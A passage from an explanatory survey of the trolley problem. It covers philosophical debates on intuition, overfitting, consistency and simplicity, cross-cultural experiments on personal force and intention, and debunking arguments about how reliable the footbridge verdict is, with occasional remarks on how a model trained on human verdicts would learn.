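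Huemer also discusses an argument by the philosopher Peter Unger, who thinks people's verdicts follow some silly rules. One is that it is harder to justify moving a person into an object than moving the object into the person. This rule would separate the footbridge case from the switch case, since the bystander on the bridge moves the man to the trolley and the bystander at the switch moves the trolley to the man. But Huemer points out that anyone who dismisses such rules relies on another intuition, that these factors are irrelevant. For the trolley pair, that intuition is part of the equivalence claim.

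Huemer most trusts formal intuitions, which constrain moral theories without approving or condemning anything. One is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. He uses it to challenge the view that some ways of harming a person are wrong even when others gain slightly more than that person loses. Suppose one act takes one unit of welfare from Ann and gives Ben two, and a second takes one unit from Ben and gives Ann two. If both harms are of the forbidden kind, each act is wrong, so doing both is wrong, even though it leaves Ann and Ben each one unit better off.

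Huemer uses this to illustrate how an argument could overturn a common conviction, and he lists several ways to avoid the conclusion. One is to define the forbidden harms so that the situation cannot arise. A defender of the footbridge verdict could say that the prohibition applies to killing, since no second act can compensate a man for his own death. Without such a reply, the argument would count against forbidding the push, whether or not the diversion is also forbidden.

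### Powers on overfitting

In curve fitting, a scientist overfits a model when she adds features to match errors in her data, which makes the model worse at predicting new cases. Powers argues that moral philosophers also risk overfitting and do little to guard against it.

Her argument depends on the difference between a moral model and a moral law. A law helps to make acts right or wrong, and it has no exceptions. A model only makes predictions, and it can be useful even if it is oversimplified. Biologists, for example, have no exceptionless law of cell membranes, but they have a model that predicts what will pass through a membrane. If philosophers are building models, they need not revise a good one whenever somebody finds a case it gets wrong.

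Powers takes her main example from Kant. One version of his basic moral principle, the formula of humanity, requires us to treat every person as an end and never merely as a means. It does not distinguish between men and women, yet Kant accepted that a husband was superior to his wife. Powers does not claim to know how he reached this view, but she suggests that we can see it as an extra parameter that makes the formula agree with what people around him thought about marriage.

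She finds four faults in a model like this. The parameter is ad hoc. A modeller willing to add such parameters could fit any data, so the fit is no evidence that the model is right. The model also predicts badly, since a belief in male superiority would equally justify unequal incomes and an unequal public life. Finally, it doesn't help the modeller find faulty data. The plain formula conflicts with the accepted verdict on marriage, which could have given Kant a reason to doubt the verdict, but adding the parameter removes the conflict.

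A learner with a fixed rule of saving the greater number would similarly treat the footbridge verdict as a possible error, whereas a learner that could add exceptions freely would add one to fit it. But Kant's example does not favour treating the two cases alike, because its simple principle is the formula of humanity, which many people would cite to explain why the bystander must not use the man on the bridge to stop a trolley. Removing an ad hoc parameter can leave a rule that still distinguishes pushing the man from diverting the trolley.

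Powers thinks the trolley literature shows the risk especially clearly, because philosophers there keep revising their principles to fit new cases. In the index of a 2022 book by Kamm, she counted 25 cases under "trolley problem", many with further variations. She allows that philosophers could have made the right choice every time, but thinks they far more likely made mistakes somewhere. She does not say which distinctions are mistakes, so her argument gives no particular reason to doubt the one between harming someone as a means and as a side effect.

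Scientists have several ways of checking for overfitting, and Powers doubts that most of them would work in ethics. They can set aside some data, build the model without it, and then see how well the model predicts it. In ethics it is not obvious which cases to set aside, or whether there are enough good ones to spare. It is also hard to tell when a prediction has failed. A forecaster who predicts clouds can look at the sky, but nobody can check in that way whether the bystander should turn the trolley. (A designer who only wants to predict people's answers avoids this problem, since she can set some answers aside and check the model against them.)

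Scientists can also ask whether a simpler model does equally well. Powers accepts simplicity in ethics only as a tiebreaker between models that are identical in every other relevant respect. A rule that approves of both acts contradicts the usual verdict on the footbridge case, while a rule with an exception for using people matches it. The two rules are therefore tied only if someone has already decided that the verdict should not count.

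As a remedy, Powers recommends fitting models only to cases that a simple recipe can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. The recipe "harm one to save many" generates both the switch case and the footbridge case. It does not clearly generate Kamm's case of the trolley and the tractor, so a modeller might reasonably leave out the tractor case. Powers would keep the footbridge case and revise a model that went clearly wrong on it.

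Powers's remedy therefore gives philosophers a reason to drop the most elaborate clauses in their principles, but not to treat the switch and footbridge cases alike. The result depends on the choice of recipe. "Redirect a threat from many people to one" is just as simple and generates the switch case without the footbridge case. Powers admits that she has no exact test for when a recipe is too complex, and that a case her remedy excludes may be important for other reasons.

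### Consistency between particular cases

People can also seek coherence by comparing cases directly, without first finding a principle. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, explains their account with an example from the Second World War. A Norwegian family takes in Jan Baalsrud, a wounded resistance fighter. The mother concludes they must surrender him, because the Nazis will kill the whole family if they find him. Her son Marius asks what she would want another family to do if he were in Jan's position. The thought of anyone surrendering Marius repels her, and she sees no relevant difference between the two young men. The family decides to save Jan.

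Campbell and Kumar call the mother's first two responses practically inconsistent, meaning that they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same. The responses did not contradict each other, since they concerned different people. Practical inconsistency arises only between cases that a person regards as alike in morally relevant respects.

A person might approve of diverting the trolley but condemn pushing the man. She then notices that each act kills one person and saves five, and she looks for a difference, such as the fact that only the man on the bridge is needed to stop the trolley. If this difference seems to her to matter morally, she has nothing to resolve. Otherwise, she feels the inconsistency and can either revise the verdict she finds less tenable or look for another difference and test it on a new case. For example, the trapdoor case would help her find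 out whether it matters that the bystander touches the man.

Moral consistency reasoning thus gives people no reason to treat two cases alike if they see a relevant difference between them, even if the death counts match. This makes it less useful for catching errors, because a person's sense of what is relevant may be wrong. A slaveholder who thinks that skin colour matters will feel no inconsistency in helping a white man and ignoring a black man in the same danger.

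Paulo accepts the account but thinks it covers too little. Most moral problems do not come in pairs, and some dilemmas do not involve inconsistent responses. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Both choices seemed right to him, and they were too different for one to show that the other was mistaken. Paulo also points out that consistency reasoning helps people reject beliefs but does not give them a rule for the next case.

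He proposes to add reasoning by analogy and a procedure modelled on the common law. A court that decides a case also states a rule, which later courts apply or refine. Someone who has thought about the trolley pair might likewise conclude that a bystander may turn a threat towards fewer people unless he needs one of those people to stop it. She would then have to apply or refine that rule in the loop case. This would turn two verdicts into a rule that can guide new verdicts. Powers, however, worries about this practice of refining a rule case by case.

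### Whether morality has to be simple

Kamm's approach is the opposite of Hanson's. In a 2007 passage that Paulo quotes, she advises philosophers to consider many cases and not to dismiss a judgment as an error just because it conflicts with a simple principle. She says they should assume that some other principle accounts for all the judgments. That principle can be simple, she adds, even if discovering it takes many complex cases.

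If she is right, the complexity of current principles may only show that the work is unfinished. But the advice to accommodate every judgment is risky. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, imagines a device that tells acids from bases with 95 percent accuracy and always gives the same answer for the same sample. A chemist with no prior reason to favour any combination of results tests 15 samples. The theory that matches all 15 readings is more probable than any single rival, but it has only about a 46 percent chance of being true. A principle that fits 15 moral intuitions as reliable as these readings could also easily be wrong about at least one case.

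Particularists reject the demand for simplicity because they do not think morality has to follow a neat set of principles. W. D. Ross, who was not a particularist but recognised several basic duties, wrote that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic". Anyone who agrees can accept that pushing is wrong and diverting is not, without first finding one principle behind both verdicts.

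Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, tries to say when the demand for simplicity is justified. He targets what he calls radical moral theorising, which often sacrifices ordinary moral judgments for consistency, simplicity and explanatory depth. He thinks its most natural justification is that a theory with these virtues is more likely to be true. Suppose there are ten kinds of act that might or might not be wrong. If they have nothing in common, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of moral facts. If a single feature makes acts wrong, and there are 20 candidates for that feature, there are at most 20 combinations. A combination that fits both hypotheses is then about 51 times as probable on the single-feature hypothesis.

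This calculation assumes that, if there are many basic duties, all 1,024 combinations are equally probable. Ross would disagree, since he thought it self-evident that we have certain duties. Zhao says that the strength of the argument depends on how plausible complex theories seem in advance and how reliable ordinary judgments are. Ross trusted those judgments and kept most of them, while Huemer trusts them less and is willing to give up more.

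The justification also requires moral realism, which Zhao defines broadly as the view that there are moral truths in a demanding sense, even if they depend on people's minds. If there are no such truths, simplicity cannot be evidence about them. Zhao finds other reasons for valuing simplicity weak. A simple theory might be more convenient, but people make most everyday moral judgments without effort, and working out which act has the best consequences can be very hard. Some people like simple theories, but Zhao thinks it would be wrongly self-assertive to use that personal preference to condemn others for not killing one person to save five.

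The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives a further reason for one rule. He objects to "dangling" distinctions, which no more general moral distinction explains. Kagan thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm is dangling, as is a slaveholder's distinction between skin colours. Zhao replies that many people accept the distinction between doing and allowing harm even after reflection. Explanations also have to stop somewhere, and Kagan's own theory stops at the distinction between producing the best outcome and failing to do so. Critics of treating the two cases differently therefore have to do more than show that its defenders cannot explain why using someone matters.

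Zhao allows smaller repairs if realism is false, such as removing distinctions that people reject on reflection. An anti-realist would then have a reason to treat the switch and footbridge cases alike if people came to reject the distinction between them, but not merely because one rule is simpler than two.

### Simplicity does not choose between approving and forbidding

Someone convinced that the cases must be treated alike still has to decide whether to approve of both acts or forbid both. "Minimise deaths" fits the usual verdict on the switch but not the one on the footbridge, and "Never kill" does the reverse. Since both rules are short and each doesn't fit one verdict, the curve-fitting method gives them the same score if the two verdicts are equally reliable and the two rules equally plausible in advance.

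The same gap appears in the wartime example. As Paulo notes, the mother could have answered Marius that a family in his position should surrender him. She would have been just as consistent. She saved Jan because she was much surer that nobody should surrender her son. Huemer attributes a similar point to moral sceptics, who say that a clash between intuitions does not show which one to give up.

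Further cases could break the tie, but by changing how well the rules fit. "Minimise deaths" also goes against the usual verdicts on the trapdoor case and the surgeon. "Never kill" goes against Foot's verdict on the tram driver and the common view that killing in self-defence can be permissible. The result depends on which cases go into the comparison and how much each miss counts. Weinberg observes that philosophers have no agreed rules for deciding why missing one intuition should count more than missing another.

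The choice of input features can accidentally determine which rule a learned model adopts. If the input contains only the two death counts, "minimise deaths" is easy to express, and "never kill" may be impossible to express. If the input instead records whether the agent would kill someone, "never kill" needs only that one feature. A simplicity prior would then favour approving of both acts with the first input and forbidding both with the second, even though the human judgments were the same.

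## Experiments and surveys on what produces the split

The switch and footbridge cases differ in several ways, so a survey of the two can show how much people's verdicts differ but not which features people respond to. Psychologists have therefore written further cases that each change only one feature.

### How far the verdicts differ

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, analysed answers from about 5,000 visitors to a website. In their version of the switch case, a passenger on a runaway train can turn it onto a side track, and 89 percent of respondents said she may do so. Only 11 percent said a man on a footbridge may shove a heavy man in front of the train. Both figures come from the first case each person read, so earlier cases could not have affected the answers.

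Different people answered the two questions, so we cannot tell directly from the figures how many individuals hold both usual verdicts. If the two groups were alike, at least 78 percent of people would give both usual verdicts when judging each case alone, because at most 11 percent reject the turn and at most 11 percent accept the shove.

The researchers also compared two versions of the loop case. In one, the man on the loop stops the train with his body. In the other, a heavy object behind him would stop it anyway, so his death is a side effect. In both, the agent throws a switch and the same number of people die. In the first version 56 percent approved, and in the second 72 percent. This 16-point gap is much smaller than the 78-point gap between turning the train and shoving the man. If the loop pair isolates the effect of using someone as a means, something else must contribute a good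 deal to the footbridge verdict.

### Changing one feature at a time

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three possible causes of the split on 332 website visitors. Each person rated harmful acts and omissions from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The cases formed 18 pairs. In six pairs, one agent acted and the other failed to act. In another six, the harm was a means in one case and a side effect in the other. In the last six, only one agent touched the victim. On average, people rated harm as worse when the agent acted, used the harm as a means or touched the victim, and the difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 pairs.

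Three of their cases change a push into a diversion one step at a time. In the first, a man pushes someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway boxcar. In the second, he pulls a lever that drops the person onto the track, as in the trapdoor case. In the third, the lever turns the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops someone in front of it there. Replacing the push with a lever raised the average rating by 1.07 points, about two-thirds of the total change, and making the death a side effect raised it by another 0.50.

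A fourth case tests the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The agent lets someone fall in front of the boxcar by not pulling a lever that would have prevented the fall. People rated this 0.70 points more permissible than dropping him. The distinction cannot explain the split between switch and footbridge, but a learner that ignored it would mispredict people's verdicts in other cases.

The size of each effect also depended on the story. Using someone as a means lowered the rating by 1.12 points in a pair about a fire but by only 0.24 in a pair about a chemical, so a single fixed penalty for using people would fit these answers badly. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, tested 46 dilemmas and found that verdicts also depended on who benefits from the sacrifice and on whether the victim could otherwise have escaped death.

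Someone who pushes with his hands both touches the victim and applies personal force. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing moral buttons*, separated the two by giving the agent a pole. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each person one of four versions of the footbridge case. The agent pushed the man with his hands, pushed him with a pole, dropped him through a trapdoor using a nearby switch, or dropped him using a distant one. Between 72 and 160 people read each version and rated how acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale.

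Neither moving the switch further away nor replacing hands with a pole made a detectable difference. But people rated pushing with the pole about 0.4 standard deviations less acceptable than using the nearby switch. Greene and colleagues concluded that the apparent effect of contact was an effect of personal force. A weak effect of contact could still go undetected in groups of this size.

A second experiment, with 91 people online, gave a similar result. In the scenario, a man in a speedboat can save five drowning swimmers only by lightening the boat, and his passenger cannot swim. Ratings on the seven-point scale averaged 2.28 when he pushes the passenger out by hand, 2.33 when he uses an oar, and 3.3 when he accelerates so that the passenger falls off the back.

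People may also doubt that one body would stop a trolley. After the footbridge question, Greene and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that things would really turn out as described, or worse or better. Those who expected a worse result tended to rate the act lower. The effect of personal force remained after the researchers had adjusted for these expectations, so doubts of this kind do not seem to explain it. (People might also have reported doubts to justify a verdict they had already reached.)

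### How force and intention combine

All four footbridge versions use the man as a means. To find out whether personal force matters when the harm is only a side effect, Greene and colleagues ran another experiment with 366 people, each of whom judged one of four cases:

- In the loop case, a man's body stops the trolley, and the agent uses no personal force.
- In the loop case with a weight behind the man, his death is a side effect, and the agent again uses no personal force.
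- In the collision case, the agent runs across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks a man off on the way. He uses personal force, but the harm is a side effect.
- In the obstacle case, the agent has to push a man off the footbridge to get to the switch. The researchers classed this harm as intended, and it involves personal force.

People rated the obstacle case as less acceptable than each of the other three, which did not differ detectably from one another. Ratings were lower only when the agent both used personal force and intended the harm. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the other.

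Greene and colleagues then sorted 19 of the cases from the 2006 experiment in the same way. The table gives the average permissibility ratings on the seven-point scale.

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |

Using someone as a means lowered the rating by 0.67 points without personal force and by 1.61 points with it. Personal force did not lower ratings when the harm was a side effect, so if the two effects were additive, the cases with both features would have averaged 3.86. The actual average was almost a full point lower. A learner that weights each feature separately, with no term for the combination, would therefore tend to judge pushes too leniently.

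The two analyses give different results for cases without personal force. The table shows a smaller but statistically significant effect of intention in these cases, while the experiment with the loop cases showed none. That experiment also contradicts the loop result from Hauser and colleagues. Greene and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the wording of the earlier study, which called the man himself a "heavy object" in one version but not the other.

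How one classifies the obstacle case also matters. The agent needs the man out of his way, but gains nothing from his death and does not use his body to stop anything. Whether the agent intends the harm is the problem of closeness, which Foot raised with her example of the trapped cavers. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that one could also raise it about the ordinary footbridge case.

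Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, calls the theory an approximation and lists results it does not explain. People rate killing in the trapdoor case as less acceptable than in the loop case, although in both the agent uses a switch and needs the victim's body to stop the trolley. One suggestion is that dropping a man onto a track is an assault even before the trolley reaches him. People also rate the ordinary push as less acceptable than the push in the obstacle case, perhaps because only the ordinary push makes use of the man. If so, people's verdicts depend on something closer to Quinn's idea of involving a person for one's own purposes than to intended harm alone.

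### The means effect across 101 studies

Single experiments have given conflicting results. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) pooled 101 published and unpublished studies, with 24,058 participants. Participants judged harm as a means 0.87 standard deviations worse than harm as a side effect when different people rated the two kinds of case (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.06), and 0.57 standard deviations worse when the same people rated both.

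Both figures fell sharply in studies without personal contact, from 0.99 to 0.41 in the first group and from 0.71 to 0.24 in the second. In studies with yes-or-no answers and no contact, the odds that people approved were 2.18 times as high for a side effect as for a means. This would turn an even division of opinion into about 69 percent approval. (For the studies with contact, the paper gives a ratio of about 19, which must be a slip somewhere, because its own confidence interval runs only from about 4.5 to 11.6.)

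The loop cases show how unsettled the smaller effect is. Feltz and May list four studies that compared the version in which the man stops the trolley with the version in which an object behind him does. Two found gaps in approval of 14 and 16 points. The other two found none, with 89 percent approving of both versions in one and 77 percent in the other. Feltz and May think the studies that missed the effect were probably too small.

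Their comparison also cannot establish the interaction that Greene and colleagues reported. In the studies they classed as having contact, the agent touches the victim when the harm is a means but not when it is a side effect. The larger difference in those studies could therefore be the effect of using someone plus a separate effect of touching him. Distinguishing this from an interaction requires cases like the collision, in which the agent uses force on someone whose death is only a side effect.

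Feltz and May consider three explanations. The first is that people do not really care whether a harm is a means, and the small remaining effect is a kind of performance error. Feltz and May doubt this because the effect appears even in studies about damaged property or lost money. The second is that contact helps people notice that an agent is using someone, much as opening one's eyes helps one notice that an object is red. The third is that people respond to the combination of contact and using someone, perhaps because it is typical of violence.

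The last two explanations suggest different predictions for a learner. If contact only draws attention to the use of a person, people who clearly understand that the man in the trapdoor case is being used should condemn dropping him about as firmly as pushing him. If the combination of contact and use matters, they should still be more lenient about the trapdoor. Verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases alone fit both explanations.

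### Whether people can explain their verdicts

A designer might hope to avoid this uncertainty by asking people for their reasons, as Cushman and colleagues did. They showed participants, side by side, pairs of cases that the participants had judged differently, and asked them to justify the difference. They counted an answer as sufficient if it named a factual difference that could account for the two ratings, even if it was not a good moral reason.

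Participants gave sufficient justifications 81 percent of the time for the difference between acting and not acting, 60 percent for contact, and 32 percent for means and side effects. In 22 percent of their answers about means and side effects, they said they were unsure how to justify their ratings. In 17 percent, compared with 13 percent for contact, they denied that the two cases differed morally, although they had just rated them differently. One participant decided that pulling a line had only seemed more passive than pushing a man, and found that view hard to defend.

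People had similar trouble explaining their verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases. Hauser and colleagues asked people who approved of turning the train but not of shoving the man to explain the difference. They excluded blank answers and those that added facts to the story, which left 330. Only 30 percent of these gave any factual difference between the cases as the reason. The share was 41 percent among people who had read moral philosophy and 27 percent among those who had not. Many others appealed to the number of lives saved in one case and to the wrongness of killing in the other, without saying why the same rule did not cover both.

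People can follow a distinction that they cannot state. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the contrasts between acts and omissions, and between means and side effects, also influence people's non-moral judgments about an event, and that these judgments help explain the moral difference. People may not need a rule about double effect. They may condemn the death on the bridge because they see it as more intended.

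A learner trained on people's explanations would learn more about action and contact than about intention, even though intention affects the verdicts. A learner trained only on verdicts could reproduce the pattern, but it would have to work out the features behind it from cases that vary them separately.

### How widely people share the pattern

The early samples came mostly from English-speaking countries. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 people, collected through the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Each participant saw the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order, with pictures of the two possible choices, and chose what the man in the picture should do.

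Averaged over countries, 81 percent chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72 percent in the loop case and 51 percent in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The footbridge figure was much higher than among the earlier website visitors, only 11 percent of whom had found pushing permissible. The new question was, if anything, more demanding, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.

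The sample may explain part of the change. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their participants were young, college-educated men. They also cite evidence that approval of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to between 45 and 60 percent among people born after 1990. Their country averages imply that at least 30 percent of people hold both usual verdicts, down from at least 78 percent among the earlier respondents. A model's approval of pushing would have conflicted with the verdicts of nearly nine in ten of the earlier respondents, but matched those of about half of Awad and colleagues' participants.

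Countries also differed in how readily people accepted any sacrifice. Participants in China and Japan accepted it less often than those in the United States, but other Asian countries varied widely. Across 23 countries, acceptance rose with relational mobility, which is how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. The correlation was 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge case. Awad and colleagues suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes someone look less trustworthy, which matters more where friends are hard to replace. If they are right, some of the variation reflects how people want others to see them.

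Smaller samples contain a few possible exceptions to the split. Among 18 American Indian or Alaska Native respondents in the study by Hauser and colleagues, 40 percent approved of turning the train and 7 percent of shoving the man, so most condemned both acts. Eighteen people are too few to support a conclusion about any population. Awad and colleagues report that Many Labs 2, a project that repeated psychology experiments in many laboratories, found significantly more approval for the loop case than for the footbridge case in 16 of 19 countries. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which Indigenous participants from the Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good. This difference in the level of approval could leave the gap between cases intact.

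Awad and colleagues argue that a universal order should be explained by basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this inference. Every known society restricts violence in some way, so similar norms could also produce a similar order.

These surveys show how common the pattern is but do not separate its causes. In *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) therefore repeated the 2009 experiments in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Before exclusions, the study of personal force had 7,744 participants, and the study of its interaction with intention had 19,340. Participants in every cluster found the sacrifice less acceptable when it involved personal force. The interaction also appeared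 in the Western cluster, but in the other two the evidence was inconclusive and depended on which participants the researchers excluded. Whether a country was individualist or collectivist made little difference.

In a smaller replication, *Effects of personal force and physical contact on moral decision-making*, Lynds and Mackinnon (2024) gave 268 people versions of the footbridge and speedboat cases. Personal force again lowered their ratings, but the study reproduced the original findings only in part. An online atlas of replications run by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, therefore records the outcome as mixed.

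Professional philosophers also give the usual verdicts, though less uniformly than the early website visitors did. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 63 percent favoured throwing the switch and 13 percent opposed it. About 22 percent favoured pushing in the footbridge case and 56 percent opposed it. The rest were undecided or gave other answers. So at most about 22 percent can have approved of both acts, and at most about 13 percent can have opposed both.

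### How much of the split is noise

The direct way to measure noise in these answers is to ask the same person about the same case twice, some time apart. The experiments on force, intention and contact did not do this. Greene's participants each judged a single version, and Cushman's rated each case once. Hauser and colleagues wrote to some participants again after an average of 20 weeks, but sent them the loop version they had not yet seen. Of the 207 who replied, 33 percent gave the two versions different verdicts, compared with 5.8 percent of people who judged both in one session. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had selected people whose first answer left room for a difference. But seeing similar cases together probably also pushed people towards equal verdicts.

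Even without a retest, the level of agreement limits how much random error there can be. Suppose each person accidentally gives the opposite of their real view with probability *e*. Even if everyone really approved of turning the train, only a share of 1 − *e* would say so. Since 89 percent did, *e* can be at most 11 percent. Errors of this kind also move every result towards 50 percent, so they shrink the measured gap between the two cases and cannot create one. The limit is weaker where opinion is divided. If half of a group approves of pushing, as in the Moral Machine data, that figure alone is compatible with any amount of random error.

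A retest would still help a learner decide how much weight to give one person's answer. If a participant condemns the push today and approves of it next week, the learner should treat either answer as weak evidence of that person's view. Averaging over many people removes much of this noise, so the difference between the cases can be very reliable even if individuals waver.

Random slips also differ from the errors Hanson discusses in his argument about curve fitting, since people who share a mistaken intuition would repeat it on every retest. The effect of personal force could therefore be stable, and present in all 45 countries, whether or not it tracks anything that matters morally. Greene distinguishes the descriptive problem of explaining when people approve of sacrificing one to save several from the normative problem of when they ought to. These experiments partly explain when people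 approve, with force and intention as the best-supported features, but they leave the normative problem open.

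## What the causes of the split show about its truth

Learning what causes a judgment can be a reason to trust it less. Suppose research shows that a defendant's race influences juries in capital cases. Race ought not to influence them, so at least some of their decisions are bad. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, takes this example from Greene, who thinks a similar argument counts against the usual verdict on the footbridge case. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It needs both a finding about causes and a moral premise, such as that race should not influence juries.

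### The argument against the footbridge verdict

The argument has three premises:

- The thought of pushing the man sets off a quick emotional response, rather like an alarm, and the thought of throwing the switch does not.
- The alarm responds to personal force, as in a push.
- Whether an agent uses personal force makes no moral difference.

If all three are true, people condemn the push because of something that does not matter, and their verdict deserves little weight.

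Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, attributes the alarm to evolution. For most of our history, people lived in small groups and could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, strangling or clubbing, so we developed an immediate emotional response to such violence. People have been able to kill a stranger by diverting a trolley for only a century or two, too short a time for evolution to have shaped our response to it. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. Since one death is a lesser tragedy than five, he thinks the bystander should push the man as well as throw the switch.

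Singer grants that experiments alone cannot prove a moral view right or wrong. But he thinks they cast doubt on reflective equilibrium, because he sees little point in fitting a theory to judgments with this kind of history.

In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) argues that moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism. His direct route discounts a judgment because it responds to something irrelevant, as in the argument above. For his indirect route, he compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which are quick emotional responses, and a manual mode, which is conscious reasoning. The automatic settings work well only where evolution, culture or personal experience has had a chance to tune them. Greene thinks trolley cases are too unfamiliar for that, so we should rely more on conscious reasoning. On this argument, if emotion leads people to condemn the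 push and reasoning leads them to approve of it, the approval deserves more trust.

The evidence for the alarm comes partly from brain scans. In studies Greene and colleagues published from 2001 onwards, dilemmas like the footbridge case produced more activity in areas that researchers associate with emotion than dilemmas like the switch case did. Brain injuries are better evidence of a cause. Patients with emotional deficits from such injuries tend to favour saving the greater number in cases like the footbridge, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions*.

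Singer also relied on reaction times. People who approved of acts like the push seemed to take longer to answer, as if they had to overcome their first response. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, points out that the averages included stories that are hardly dilemmas, such as one about a man who hires a rapist to attack his wife so that she will appreciate his comfort. Nearly everyone quickly rejected the acts in these stories, which made rejection in general look fast. When Greene's team left such stories out, they found no reliable difference in reaction time between approving and rejecting.

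Berker also notes that the early studies asked about the trolley's driver rather than the bystander, and Foot's rule already allows the driver to turn the trolley. Berker still accepts that something like Greene's theory may well be true. The direct route requires only a modest version of that theory, in which an emotional response contributes a good deal to the verdict against pushing.

### Consequences, norms and inaction

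The indirect route depends on the full theory that emotion produces judgments based on rights and duties while reasoning produces judgments based on consequences. Dale and Gawronski (2022) argue in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that this theory fails once researchers measure the two kinds of judgment separately.

Ordinary trolley questions cannot show whether a person is responding to the consequences. Two people may both approve of throwing the switch to save five, even though one would not throw it to save a single person and the other would throw it regardless of the numbers. Only the first is responding to the consequences, but a standard survey records the same answer for both.

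The CNI model, named after its three parameters, uses four kinds of dilemma instead of one. In some a moral norm forbids an act, and in others a norm requires it. In each group the benefits of the act sometimes exceed the costs and sometimes fall short of them. From the pattern of answers, researchers estimate a person's sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to norms (*N*) and general preference for inaction (*I*). All three run from 0 to 1. When a norm forbids an act that does more good than harm, as in the trolley cases, the model gives the probability of choosing to act as

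*C* + (1 − *C*) × (1 − *N*) × (1 − *I*).

Suppose *C* and *N* are both 0.3 and *I* is 0.5, which makes the probability about 54 percent. If a distracting task lowers it to 50 percent, *C* could have fallen to about 0.23 or *I* could have risen to about 0.6. Researchers can find out which by looking at forbidden acts that do more harm than good. The fall in *C* would raise the probability of choosing those acts from about 25 percent to 27 percent, while the rise in *I* would lower it to about 20 percent.

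Gawronski's team ran this kind of test. If weighing costs and benefits takes conscious effort, a distracting task should lower *C*. But the task left *C* unchanged and raised *I*, so distraction only made participants more reluctant to act. The team also varied personal involvement by asking some participants whether an act was acceptable and others whether they would do it. Greater involvement should arouse more emotion and so, on Greene's theory, raise *N*, but it lowered *N* and raised *I*.

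A defender of the theory can say that reluctance to act is the emotional response. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin argue that a bias against action helps to explain judgments based on duty and is not an alternative to them. A distracting task would then raise *I* by weakening people's control over their emotions. But Dale and Gawronski cite another experiment, in which putting people in a happy mood lowered *N* and did not change *I*. If happiness weakens the emotional response and that response produces reluctance to act, *I* should have fallen. They conclude that the theory can fit one set of findings only by assuming the opposite of what it needs for another.

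These results weaken the indirect route much more than the direct one. Asking people what they would do instead of what is acceptable is not the same change as replacing a switch with a push. Dale and Gawronski themselves accept that personal force strongly influences trolley verdicts and is morally irrelevant, but they think this shows only that people are going wrong somewhere.

### How much work the science does

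Berker's main objection is that the argument depends almost entirely on its moral premise, that personal force does not matter. If that premise is true and people condemn the push because of personal force, their verdict is suspect whether the response is emotional or intellectual, and whether or not it evolved.

He also considers arguments that rely more heavily on the science. The claim that emotions are unreliable needs a defence, since many philosophers think emotions help us to notice what matters. It is also hard to show that the alarm is a mental shortcut that goes wrong in unusual cases. Psychologists can identify shortcuts in reasoning about probability because they already know the right answers, but the two sides dispute the right answers in the trolley cases. The fact that the alarm evolved is no reason to trust it less than our capacity for counting lives, which presumably evolved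 as well.

Singer denies that evolution explains the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. He suggests that this judgment may be a rational intuition, since natural selection would not have given us an impartial concern for strangers. Berker finds this hard to believe. Even if Singer is right, the judgment does not settle the footbridge case, because people who condemn the push can agree that five deaths are worse than one and still deny that this is always a good enough reason to kill.

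Berker then imagines the most favourable discovery a neuroscientist could make, that some part of the brain is active both whenever people commit an obvious logical error and whenever they have a certain moral intuition. He would want to know whether the intuition rests on the same error. If it does, the error is the reason to reject the intuition, and the scan was only a useful hint about where to look.

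Lott goes further and argues that the origins of a moral inclination play no real part in justifying or refuting it. If we can find a good reason for condemning an act, the condemnation stands whatever caused our inclination. Without such a reason, we should probably stop condemning the act, even if we know nothing about evolution.

This seems too strong for trolley cases. Many people cannot say why pushing is wrong but treat their firm verdict as evidence that there is a reason, and Kamm's method of testing principles against cases depends on giving such verdicts weight. For these people, what caused the verdict does matter. Someone whose only thermometer hangs above a radiator should trust it less on learning where it hangs, because she already knows that a radiator heats the air near it without warming the rest of the house. To discount a moral verdict in the same way, she would need to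 know that the factor that caused it makes no moral difference.

### Personal force is only part of the cause

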